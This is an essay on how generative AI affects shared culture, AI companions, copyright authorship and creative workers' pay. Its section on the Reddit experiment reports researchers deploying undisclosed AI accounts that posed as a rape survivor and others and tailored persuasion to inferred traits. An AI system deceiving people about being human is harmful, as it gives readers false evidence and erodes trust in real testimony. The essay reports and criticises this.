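Suppose a council plans to close a town's swimming pool. Forty parents want to protest, but each will go only if she expects at least ten others, because a small protest would be embarrassing. On Friday, the local television channel shows a film about a town that saved its pool by filling the council chamber with people in yellow swimming caps. Everybody in town watches the channel on Fridays, so on Monday each parent can put on a yellow cap and expect others to join her.

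Suppose a streaming service recommends the same film to each parent separately, with no sign that anyone else has seen it. All forty have the same idea and stay at home. If software makes a different film for each parent, they may be just as moved, but a yellow cap will mean nothing to a neighbour whose film was about rubber ducks.

The parents could create common knowledge in a group chat too, but only among people who have each other's numbers. The television film also reaches parents who have never met.

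Benedict Anderson made a similar argument about whole countries in *Imagined Communities* (1983). Few people read Latin, so early printers seeking more customers published in everyday languages, in forms that speakers of many dialects could read. Readers of a newspaper in one of these languages knew that thousands of strangers were reading it the same morning, and could come to think of them as fellow countrymen. Other scholars put more weight on schools, armies or older ethnic ties. Coordination isn't always good, since the same newspapers could rouse their readers for war.

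### Choosing for one person and making for one person

Recommender systems personalise selection, giving each person different items from a common catalogue. Personalised generation makes an item for one person, such as a storybook that Gemini writes from a parent's description.

Selection can leave people with less in common even if they watch as much as before. If half the staff of a large company have seen the same film, the chance that two employees picked at random have both seen it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If a recommender instead spreads the same number of viewings over ten films, each seen by a different 5% of the staff, the chance that two employees have seen the same film falls to 10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5%.

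People who saw one of the ten films can still find each other, for example on a fan forum. A film generated for one viewer has no such forum, and no colleague will have seen it unless the viewer sends them a copy.

### Sora, Vibes and songs on request

Most products that people associate with personalised generation mix personal and shared media. OpenAI's Sora app, launched on 30 September 2025, let people make short videos from a written description, including videos of friends who had agreed to appear, and share them in a feed. Meta had launched a similar feed, Vibes, a few days earlier. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, asked whether TikTok's model can work when nearly everyone involved is a bot. But people wrote the descriptions, and a popular clip could reach as many viewers as any other video.

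Sora lasted about seven months. A notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) lists the product as unavailable from 26 April 2026. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) dates the shutdown to March, presumably because OpenAI announced it then, and attributes it to how much computing power Sora used. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of wider cuts to side projects that needed many servers, and notes that xAI and Google kept theirs going. The closure therefore shows that Sora wasn't worth the computing power to OpenAI, but it is much weaker evidence of whether people wanted it.

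Sora may return as a professional tool, sold by a startup to film and television makers. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to the startup, whose founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would get the model itself. Meta was testing a separate app for Vibes in early 2026 but has published no audience figures that could be compared with Deezer's.

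Other tools make whole episodes or songs. The startup Fable showed AI-made episodes of *South Park* in 2023, without the owners' involvement, and later opened Showrunner, a service that animates a scene or episode from a user's description. Suno makes a complete song from a line of text. *Billboard* reported in November 2025 that Suno was making 7 million songs a day, according to its documents for investors. Some months later, Deezer counted only about 1% as many fully AI-generated uploads a day from all generators. Nearly all of Suno's songs seem to stay with the people who made them, though many must be failed attempts that nobody replayed. Udio's users have less choice about this, because Udio stopped letting them download their songs after settling a lawsuit with Universal Music in October 2025.

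### Whether audiences are breaking up

Television audiences split up long before AI could make a programme. About 106 million Americans watched the last episode of *M\*A\*S\*H* in 1983, and no scripted programme has come close since. Live events have kept their audiences much better, and the 2025 Super Bowl drew a record of about 128 million viewers. But the US population had grown by over 100 million since 1983, so the Super Bowl reached under 40% of Americans, compared with about 45% for *M\*A\*S\*H*, even though the ratings company Nielsen had begun to count more viewers in bars and other people's homes.

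Programmes with smaller audiences can still share many of the same viewers. In a 2012 paper, James Webster and Thomas Ksiazek examined Nielsen data on 236 American television channels and websites and found that their audiences overlapped heavily. People who used an obscure outlet generally used the big ones as well. The data are older than TikTok, so they can't show whether this holds for today's feeds. The more recent Netflix experiment suggests that better recommendations make viewing only slightly less concentrated. China's AI dramas have a few huge hits and many flops, which is an extreme version of the pattern already seen in films and songs.

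There is little direct evidence on whether people want media that nobody else has seen. A small experiment by Gus Cooney, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson in 2014 suggests a drawback that they may not anticipate. In each group of four people, one watched a highly rated video while the other three watched a worse one, then all four chatted for a few minutes. The person who had seen the better video felt worse afterwards than the others, apparently because they were left out of the conversation. Other people asked to predict the result expected the opposite. If this holds outside the laboratory, viewers could keep choosing films made just for them and feel a little lonelier each time.

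It was only a short video and a short chat among strangers, though. At home, people often turn private things into shared ones. Each December, Spotify gives every user their own summary of the year's listening, and users post these summaries for friends to laugh at.

### AI stars

A synthetic participant is an AI system that takes part in social life as if it were a person or a public figure. Its effect on shared culture depends a good deal on who knows that it is artificial. Everybody knows that a labelled virtual star is artificial. The user of an AI companion knows this too, but their conversations are private. People who talk with an undisclosed bot think it is a person.

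Tilly Norwood is a computer-generated actress that the production company Particle6 launched in autumn 2025. CP24's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026) reports that Norwood had no film role until July 2026, when the company announced the character's first feature. CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* reports that Norwood's creator expects "art will be imitating life". In The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film*, the American actors' union objects that Norwood has "no life experience to draw from" and that audiences aren't interested in such work.

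The union is protecting its members' contracts and wages. Its claim about audiences is doubtful, since hundreds of millions of people in China watch dramas without actors. Producers decide whom to cast, so Norwood's months without work are better evidence of Hollywood's attitudes than of filmgoers'.

An AI character can also become part of a shared culture. In January 2025 Neuro-sama, an AI character that plays games and chats on the streaming site Twitch, broke the site's record for paid support during a single event. Its viewers know it is software, and they know the other viewers know. They watch it at the same time, repeat its jokes and argue about what it will do next. Much of the fun comes from its human programmer, who appears alongside it and often loses arguments with it. These fans have more common knowledge than someone who watches a human-made film that nobody else has seen.

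### The Reddit experiment

People on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, but in April 2025 its moderators revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had spent about four months posting there with AI accounts. The accounts made more than 1,700 comments while posing as people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers used a model to guess the other person's age, sex and politics from earlier posts and tailor the reply to them.

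The researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that telling people would have ruined the test. They reported in a draft that the bots' success rate was several times that of human commenters. After an outcry and a threat of legal action from Reddit, they decided not to publish.

The harm went beyond persuasion, because people read such forums partly to learn what others believe and have experienced, and an invented survivor gives them false evidence about both. In the swimming pool town, fifty bots announcing that they had bought yellow caps could convince a parent that a crowd was coming to the town hall, and she would arrive to find nobody else there. Once the bots are exposed, some readers will suspect that the next real survivor who tells her story is also a bot. A law requiring bots to identify themselves helps only against operators who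 obey it.

### Character.AI

Companion apps are a large business. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues give a figure of 660 million users for the Chinese companion XiaoIce. Many people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT for companionship. When Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults, a third had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly to general assistants, and 4% did so daily.

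Character.AI is an American service whose users talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors or people they have invented. Many of its users were teenagers. One was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the chatbots (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). In early 2026 the company settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide.

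Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its assets included years of intimate conversations. Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block the sale, and say the data cover more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI named it in court documents. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. The backer was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

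Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, up from the $10 million it first offered. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) also reports that Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The company says that users will keep their characters and chat histories, and that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer. The sale still needs the court's approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. If it goes through, any character that an adult user regards as a friend will pass to the buyer, along with the user's chat history.

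### Whether companions make people less lonely

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for the claim in its title. The researchers measured people's loneliness before and after a session with an AI companion, and found that it eased loneliness about as much as talking with another person and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further experiment, the companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week. Feeling that somebody was listening seems to have helped most. People also underestimated how much better they would feel.

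Longer trials have been less encouraging. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, chatting with a bot designed as the ideal supportive friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. The bot improved students' mood more than the journal did, which fits the benefit De Freitas and colleagues found when they measured feelings around the time of the conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. Loneliness didn't differ between the groups, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

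*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed trial. It used a language model whose internal numbers had been adjusted by a chosen amount to make it warmer and more relationship-seeking, or colder and more formal. The 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People at first found the warm versions more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Yet people with warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional health or loneliness.

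About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers associate with dependence. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a warm model produces one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people. The evidence for that figure is fairly weak, but the fading appeal matters for how developers train models. Developers usually ask raters to judge single conversations, when a warm model is most appealing, which creates the same problem as ranking a feed by clicks.

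Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer were lonelier at the end and socialised less, even after accounting for how lonely they were at the start. But the researchers didn't assign how long people talked, and someone whose marriage is collapsing, for example, may talk more and feel lonelier. The trial also had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot.

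*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again twelve months later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship later, whatever their original reason for using it. Continued heavy use was associated with less time spent with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. These links were small. The study measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so it can't show whether people saw less of their friends because they used the chatbot or used the chatbot because they already saw less of their friends.

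*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. People who increased their use of social chatbots later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a loss of connection.

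Elizabeth Dunn, who led the student trial, points out that students have plenty of chances to meet people and says companions might help isolated elderly people more. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being, though they may have been unhappy to begin with. A trial with housebound people would help settle this, and it would need to run for months rather than weeks.

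### Talking to something with no stake

Even if AI companions did cure loneliness, they might leave people with fewer shared stories. Suppose a man tells a friend about his late uncle, who once drove a tractor to a wedding. The friend may retell the story, correct a detail, or mention an uncle of her own. Because she lives in the same place, she will also be at the next wedding. If he tells a companion instead, he may get a warmer response, but the story goes no further. Zhang and colleagues note that time spent with a companion is time not spent with friends and family, so companions also affect people who have never used one.

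The man also misses a chance to be useful. In the student trial, the bot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to reciprocate when they were talking with a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who ran the trial, thinks the problem may be that "you never have the chance to give something back". In an interview with Fortune (2026), the psychologist Nicholas Epley goes further, arguing that a chatbot gives people no sense of being known by someone, because in the end "there's nothing there".

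One reply is that novels and gods were never human partners either. Readers have wept over Anna Karenina for a century and a half, though she can't hear them or give anything back. Countless people have found comfort in talking to a god every night, although believers would say that the god does listen and has a greater stake in the matter than any friend. This reply seems right as far as it goes. A one-sided relationship can still be among the most important in somebody's life, so the lack of a human at the other end isn't enough to make AI companions worthless.

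Novels and gods are shared, whereas an AI companion has a different conversation with each user. Two strangers can discuss whether Anna Karenina should have left her husband, and a congregation prays aloud together, which is the sort of ritual Chwe had in mind. Novels and gods also make demands, while a companion can change its character to suit the user. Readers have to accept Anna's death even if they object to it, and many gods expect their followers to fast.

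Users have begun to make up for some of this among themselves. Fang and colleagues mention a Reddit community about AI companions with 2.3 million members, and many of the characters come from films and books the members already share. A companion that thousands of people discuss is more like a novel than one that only a single person has used. Its users still depend on the company that runs it, however, whereas someone with a copy of *Anna Karenina* can keep reading it after the publisher goes bankrupt.

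## Authorship when people create with AI

Tolstoy is the author of *Anna Karenina* in every ordinary sense. The book exists because of him, he chose its words, and he meant something by Anna's death. When his magazine editor refused to print the last part because of its views on a war in the Balkans, Tolstoy published it himself and took the criticism.

Causing a work, controlling its expression, answering for it and meaning something by it are separate things. A person causes a work if it would not exist without them. They control its expression if they decide the particular words, notes or colours, not just the general subject. They answer for it if they take the blame when it is false, cruel or stolen. They mean something by it if they use it to tell or show somebody something.

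Long before AI, a person could buy a printed sympathy card and mean all of it without having controlled any of the wording. AI makes it common for people to use text whose wording they barely controlled. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which most of the books did not exist. The freelancer Marco Buscaglia had generated the list with AI and hadn't checked it. He and the newspaper had to answer for the list, even though he had controlled very little of it.

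### From a spell-checker to an agent

The table gives rough answers for six cases, assuming that the person publishes the result.

| Case | Caused it | Controlled its expression | Answers for it | Meant something by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist with a spell-checker | Yes | Almost entirely | Yes | Yes |
| Photographer | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| Film director | Yes, with a crew | Largely, through other people | Yes, with the producers | Yes |
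| One-line prompt | Yes | Hardly at all | Yes | Sometimes |
| A thousand prompts, then a choice | Yes | Somewhat | Yes | Usually |
| Agent working for hours from one sentence | Yes | Hardly at all | Yes | Sometimes |

Causing and answering barely vary, so most arguments about AI and authorship are really about control and meaning.

Photographers once had to argue that they were authors. A printing company copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde and claimed that a camera merely records what is in front of it. In 1884 the US Supreme Court sided with Sarony, because he had posed Wilde and arranged the costume, the draperies and the light.

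A film director may never touch the camera, but can ask an actor to repeat a line more quietly and keep everything else the same. The director also leaves many details to the crew. A costume designer who picks a grey coat has a reason for it. Delegating to a model is different because there may be nobody who meant anything by the coat it picks.

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won the digital art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, is the best-documented case of heavy prompting. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen entered prompts into the image generator Midjourney at least 624 times and got four pictures each time. He picked one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it.

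That makes about 2,500 pictures. Choosing one of them gives about as much information as answering eleven yes-or-no questions, which can single out one item among 2,048. A second sentence in the prompt could easily give more. So selection gives much less control than the hours of work suggest. But Allen was also revising his prompts towards a picture he had in mind, which is good evidence that he meant something by it.

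An AI agent made a video for "I'm Upping My P(doom)", a comic song about AI risk ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe). In *Everything I know about AI regulation I learned from music videos*, Guadamuz (2026) traces how the song and video were made. An internet user called osmarks assembled the lyrics from another user's opening verse and chorus, lines from members of a chat group, and some help from an older Claude model. The music generator Udio generated a sung version in 2024, and in September 2026 someone used Suno to make another. John Heibel then asked Claude Opus 5.5 for a video, with almost no direction beyond using a certain mascot and finding interesting visuals for each lyric. The model wrote the whole animation as code in two runs, along with a style guide for its subagents.

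People wrote most of the jokes but did not choose most of the pictures. The copyright scholar Guadamuz asks who the author is but leaves his answer for another post.

### Where the law draws the line

American courts have ruled that a machine can't be an author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his program, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. One reason was that the statute measures copyright by the author's life plus 70 years and lets widows and children inherit rights. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Thaler had claimed no human contribution, so the courts didn't have to decide how much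 is enough for copyright.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that using AI as an aid doesn't affect copyright protection, that purely generated material gets none, and that officials must judge everything in between case by case. It found that prompts alone, with the technology then generally available, did not give a person enough control to count as the author of the output. The Office compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright in the style of Shakespeare gets one, but the software picks the rhymes and the words. The report likens revising a prompt to "re-rolling" the dice (quoted in the National Law Review).

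People can still register what they wrote or drew themselves, and the way they selected, arranged or altered the machine's output. By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI. According to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence and copyright*, one of them, *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, consists entirely of AI-generated parts and was registered because of how a person chose and combined them. Allen could probably have registered his retouching too, but he refused to disclaim the Midjourney image underneath, and sued.

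Allen argues that the Office applies a double standard, since photographers get copyright even when chance decides much of the picture. The Office's 2025 report had already considered Jackson Pollock's drip paintings. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report*, the Office concluded that the amount of human control matters and the predictability of the result does not. That reasoning works for Pollock, who chose the paint and moved his own arm, but less well for a street photographer who gets undisputed copyright after shooting 2,000 frames of strangers and keeping one.

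The Office has a better reply, but it will weaken as image models change. Nothing in the record suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th, so he could only accept or reject a whole picture. The Office concedes in its brief that the case doesn't concern newer models, which let people edit an image step by step in plain English. Someone who tells one of these models to dim the lamp and leave the rest alone is doing roughly what a director does. The federal court in Colorado had not ruled as of July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

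Ankit Sahni's lawsuit from May 2026 may be harder for the Copyright Office to defend against. Sahni photographed a sunset and had software repaint it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused registration, though the composition came from his photograph. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) points out that it is unclear what he could disclaim. Even if Sahni or Allen wins, the court might only order the Office to look at the facts more closely.

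In China's best-known ruling, by contrast, the Beijing Internet Court held in November 2023 that a man named Li was the author of a picture of a young woman he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. A blogger had used the picture beside a poem without his permission, and the court awarded Li 500 yuan (about $70). It reasoned that his choice and order of prompts, his settings and his adjustments reflected his own aesthetic judgement. The US Copyright Office would treat most of those choices as mere ideas.

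Later Chinese decisions have been stricter. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a claim over Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs because the claimant couldn't document any creative process behind them. The two countries' positions may be getting closer. Guadamuz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, finds an emerging consensus in China, Britain and the United States that output AI generates autonomously gets no protection and that work with enough human intervention may. The three countries still differ on how much intervention is enough.

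### Who decides what in practice

Musicians and film-makers divide the work with AI in very different ways. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics for Xania Monet, an AI singer whose songs reached *Billboard*'s charts in 2025. Suno generates the melody, the arrangement and a voice that isn't any real person's. Listeners moved by the words are responding to something Jones meant, but no singer felt the emotion they may hear in a catch in the voice. Jones may still have kept that version because of the catch.

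David Fincher started with far more control. He had actors, a crew and a studio for his film *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, and reportedly used AI tools for post-production. *David Fincher's New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that after early screenings, critics complained of faces that changed within a scene and garbled fine detail. Fincher is famous for correcting flaws that nobody else would notice, so the critics were partly complaining that he had approved these. Viewers blamed him because he was the author, and nobody suggested that someone else was.

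Fully generated films now reach cinemas as well. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in December 2026 to mixed reviews, and *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026) describes it as the first AI-generated film in theatres. In *AI didn't ruin these films. It made them possible* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that she went to an AI film festival expecting slop and was surprised by how much humanity she saw on the screen. This is one visitor's impression, and the festival had already selected the films.

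### The quarrel over *The Everhalls*

At the end of November 2026, somebody posted *The Everhalls*, a two-minute AI film, on X, and people argued about it for a week. In the film, figures in orange robes come out of a giant head to guide a wizard with a galaxy for a crown, in the saturated colours of 1970s psychedelic cinema. Many opponents of AI art admitted that it looked good.

Critics complained that the AI-generated film looked good but offered nothing more. Landymore (2026), in *This Specific AI Video Is Tearing Society Apart*, quotes a viewer who liked the film and wanted to defend AI art, but found that it "falls apart under any critical analysis". On this view, polish used to be evidence that somebody had cared about a work, but AI can produce polish without that care. Viewers therefore look for a meaning that was never there and mistake style for art, as people do with kitsch. Another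 viewer argued that weird art is compelling because it seems to contain more to discover, such as a vision or a set of influences.

Defenders replied that making such a film without AI would have taken a huge budget, that it must have taken a lot of deliberation, and that it gave them a feeling they hadn't had before. The first point is about cost and doesn't address the charge. The third isn't enough by itself, since a sunset can also give someone a new feeling.

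The deliberation claim is better supported. The maker is Dev Walker, a musician and film-maker who publishes as Glumlot. *The bizarre true story behind that trippy AI film* (Phillipson, 2026) draws on an interview in which he said that most of his videos come from his dreams and experiences. He is a lucid dreamer who gets around in his dreams by flying, so people fly through his films. Somebody who watched several of them could notice this, which is the sort of discovery the critic said was missing.

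Incoherence also doesn't prove that nobody meant anything. Luis Buñuel and Salvador Dalí wrote *Un Chien Andalou* in 1929 under a rule that they would reject any image with a rational explanation, but they rejected images one at a time. Walker's dreams account for the flying, but it is much less clear that he decided on the robes or the head. The charge of emptiness is therefore too strong for Walker's film as a whole, though it may be fair for much of what is in the frame. Some viewers also objected that the model took the style from older films without permission, an issue that belongs with the lawsuits over training data.

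### Blind tests and labels

Just knowing that a film is AI-made could make it seem empty. Experimenters can test this by hiding who made a work or lying about it.

When creators hide their use of AI, audiences often prefer the AI work. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed people poems by ten famous English-language poets alongside imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Their 1,634 readers told them apart correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Other readers, who were told nothing about who wrote the poems, rated the imitations higher. The participants seldom read poetry, and Porter and Machery suggest that they preferred the AI poems because these were simpler, and mistook the difficulty of the real ones for a machine's incoherence.

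Scott Alexander, a blogger, gave about 11,000 readers 50 pictures and asked which were AI-made. The median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The two pictures most often named as favourites were AI-made, even among people who said they loathed AI art. Alexander had picked the pictures himself and left out AI images with obvious faults, so the test compared human art with the better AI images.

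Expert readers are harder to please, but they sometimes prefer AI writing. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in short passages, which readers compared blind. Experts from creative writing programmes strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions and examples. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages.

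Labels have the opposite effect. In 2023, Lucas Bellaiche and co-authors showed people AI-made pictures, half of them randomly labelled as human work. People liked the "human" ones more, and the gap was widest when they judged how profound a picture was and how much it was worth. Daniel Shank and co-authors found in the same year that listeners liked music less if they believed an AI had composed it.

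Prejudice probably explains part of the gap, but the pattern in Bellaiche's results suggests another cause. A picture's beauty is mostly on its surface, while its profundity depends on somebody having had something to express, so learning that nobody did is relevant. In a 2023 study of advertising and campaign texts by Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline, people rated a text higher when they knew a person had written it, but barely lower when they knew an AI had.

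Blind tests measure how good a work seems, and labelled tests also measure the value people place on a human maker. That value can affect people's choices only if they know who made a work, and the AI-assisted novels sold on Amazon were not labelled as AI-assisted.

The label can even attract people. Guadamuz had always disliked AI music until he saw the videos that followed Heibel's, a genre fans call "slopcore". Nearly all of them are about AI itself, and he thinks that is part of why he likes them.

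### Authorship of a song and authorship of a change in music

Human authorship of cultural change is the extent to which people's choices determine which variants arise and which spread. It is a property of a whole culture over time, so counting the authors of individual works doesn't measure it.

Suppose a country has 1,000 songwriters. Each writes her own words about her own life, picks one of twenty tunes that an assistant offers, and takes responsibility for the result. Every song has an author in all four senses, though the songwriter has only partial control. Streaming software then selects the fifty songs that most people hear, and the next year's songwriters learn from those fifty. Over ten years, the country's music becomes slower and sadder.

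One way to find out who is responsible for a drift in music is to consider replacing parts of the system. If a different 1,000 songwriters would have produced much the same drift, but a different AI assistant or ranking formula would have changed its direction, then the songwriters had little influence on the drift, even though people wrote every song. No songwriter would have noticed losing anything, and the songs' copyright registrations would all be in order.

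People can also shape culture that has no clear author. Folk songs and slang usually have no known author, yet people made all the changes to them. Heibel's video hardly has an author, if authorship means control. But people decided that it was funny, and within two weeks others were making rival versions with paper cut-outs, blocky 3D figures and moving type. Fans now rank more than 620 slopcore videos by voting on them in pairs. So far people are choosing which pictures spread, though machines drew most of them.

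## Whether people can still earn a living from creative work

Fans make and rank slopcore videos without pay, but professional illustrators need clients or royalties to earn a living. AI can reduce their income by replacing their work (substitution) or by crowding the market with competing work (dilution). It can also reduce the number of future illustrators by eliminating the junior jobs in which they would have trained (lost apprenticeship).

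Suppose an illustrator draws for cookbooks. A publisher that used to commission twelve pictures a year from her now generates them with AI, which is substitution. She also sells prints on a website where sellers now offer three times as many prints while buyers spend the same as before. She therefore sells fewer, an effect called dilution, even though no print buyer has replaced her with AI. She learned her trade at 22 by drawing onions for a studio's smaller clients, and the studio now generates those drawings. The loss of this entry-level work doesn't reduce her own income, but it means no 22-year-old is learning the trade to succeed her.

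### The royalty pool

Dilution is easiest to calculate in music streaming, because services divide a pool of money. Spotify puts roughly two-thirds of its music revenue into royalties. Most services then pay according to each track's share of streams:

payment to a track = pool × (the track's streams ÷ all streams)

Suppose the royalty pool for one month is $1 million and people play 100 million streams, 2 million of them of fully AI-generated tracks. A folk singer has 100,000 streams.

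| | AI tracks share the pool | AI tracks excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Streams that count | 100 million | 98 million |
| Payment per stream | 1.00 cent | 1.02 cents |
| Folk singer | $1,000 | $1,020 |
| All human-made tracks | $980,000 | $1,000,000 |
| AI tracks | $20,000 | $0 |

A 2% share of streams takes 2% of the royalty pool from everyone else. A singer who would otherwise earn $1,000 would lose only $20, but on a service that pays out $10 billion a year, as Spotify did in 2024, the same share would come to $200 million.

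If 85% of the plays of AI tracks are fraudulent, as they were at the peak on Deezer, and the service withholds payment for those plays, AI tracks receive only about 0.3% of the pool, or $3 of the singer's money. Excluding AI tracks also doesn't bring back the listeners musicians have lost to them. If the singer had lost 10,000 plays to AI tracks, she would earn about $918 after the exclusion, $82 less than before.

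Luminate's *How Music Streaming Services Are Managing AI Content* describes proposals to pay a lower rate for AI tracks, or to divide each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber plays. Under the second proposal, a fraudster's automated account could never generate more in royalties than its own subscription fee.

### What YouTube and Spotify pay for

On 4 December 2026 YouTube announced that it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from the royalties it pays from music subscriptions. Diab (2026), who runs YouTube's business with record companies, writes in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that this money "should benefit the people who make the music". The excluded tracks can still earn advertising money, and musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song keep their subscription royalties.

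*YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that record executives had lobbied YouTube for months. The quoted phrase is Diab's, but Diab also said that the financial effect on artists so far was not significant, and declined to say how much AI music YouTube carries. Both statements could be true if AI music's share is small and growing. The new rule presumably costs YouTube very little, since it divides the same money among fewer tracks.

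YouTube will have to decide which tracks are fully AI, using its own detection software, uploaders' disclosures and digital watermarks. Xania Monet would be a hard case, because Telisha Jones writes the lyrics and Suno generates all the audio. Anyone whose royalties depend on the classification also has a reason to add a verse of their own so that a track doesn't count as fully AI.

Under guidance in force since 16 July 2026, YouTube bars three kinds of channel from earning money through its Partner Program, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). The guidance excludes channels of generic or repetitive videos, channels built on emotional manipulation (such as endless animals in distress), and channels where an AI persona poses as an expert on subjects such as health or law. Only the rule on personas is specifically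 about AI. YouTube's published policy still allows people to earn money when they use AI to visualise a character and story they invented. Reviewers can't watch everything, so they may judge a channel by its main theme and its newest and most viewed videos.

Spotify pays for AI music but promotes less of it. In September 2025 it said it treats all music equally, whatever tools people used to make it. By October 2026 it had kept more than 50 million tracks it classed as spam or "slop" out of its recommendations that year, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026). It also puts an "AI Persona" badge on artists who seem not to exist, and does not recommend their music by default.

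Since April 2024, Spotify has paid royalties only on recordings with at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months. Spotify says the payments it stopped had averaged $0.03 a month per track and totalled $40 million a year, which now goes to tracks above the threshold. *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) reports that Spotify describes the threshold as a defence against AI tracks. It also applies to human musicians, so a schoolteacher whose song gets 900 plays in a year earns nothing from it. Tidal, a smaller service, went further. It ended royalties for fully AI tracks in July 2026 and then announced a ban on them from 9 December.

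### Freelancers and illustrators

The substitution of AI for human work is easiest to see on freelance platforms, because clients there can stop hiring at short notice. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites a study by Demirci and co-authors that compared job posts for writing and coding with posts for work that depends more on manual skills. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, writing and coding posts had fallen by 21% relative to the comparison group. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators were released.

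The loss to individual freelancers looks smaller. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) covers a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou in which freelancers in writing occupations exposed to AI got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5% less a month than freelancers in less exposed ones. Highly rated freelancers did no better than the rest. A 5% loss is bearable, but all these figures describe the first months of a technology that has improved greatly since.

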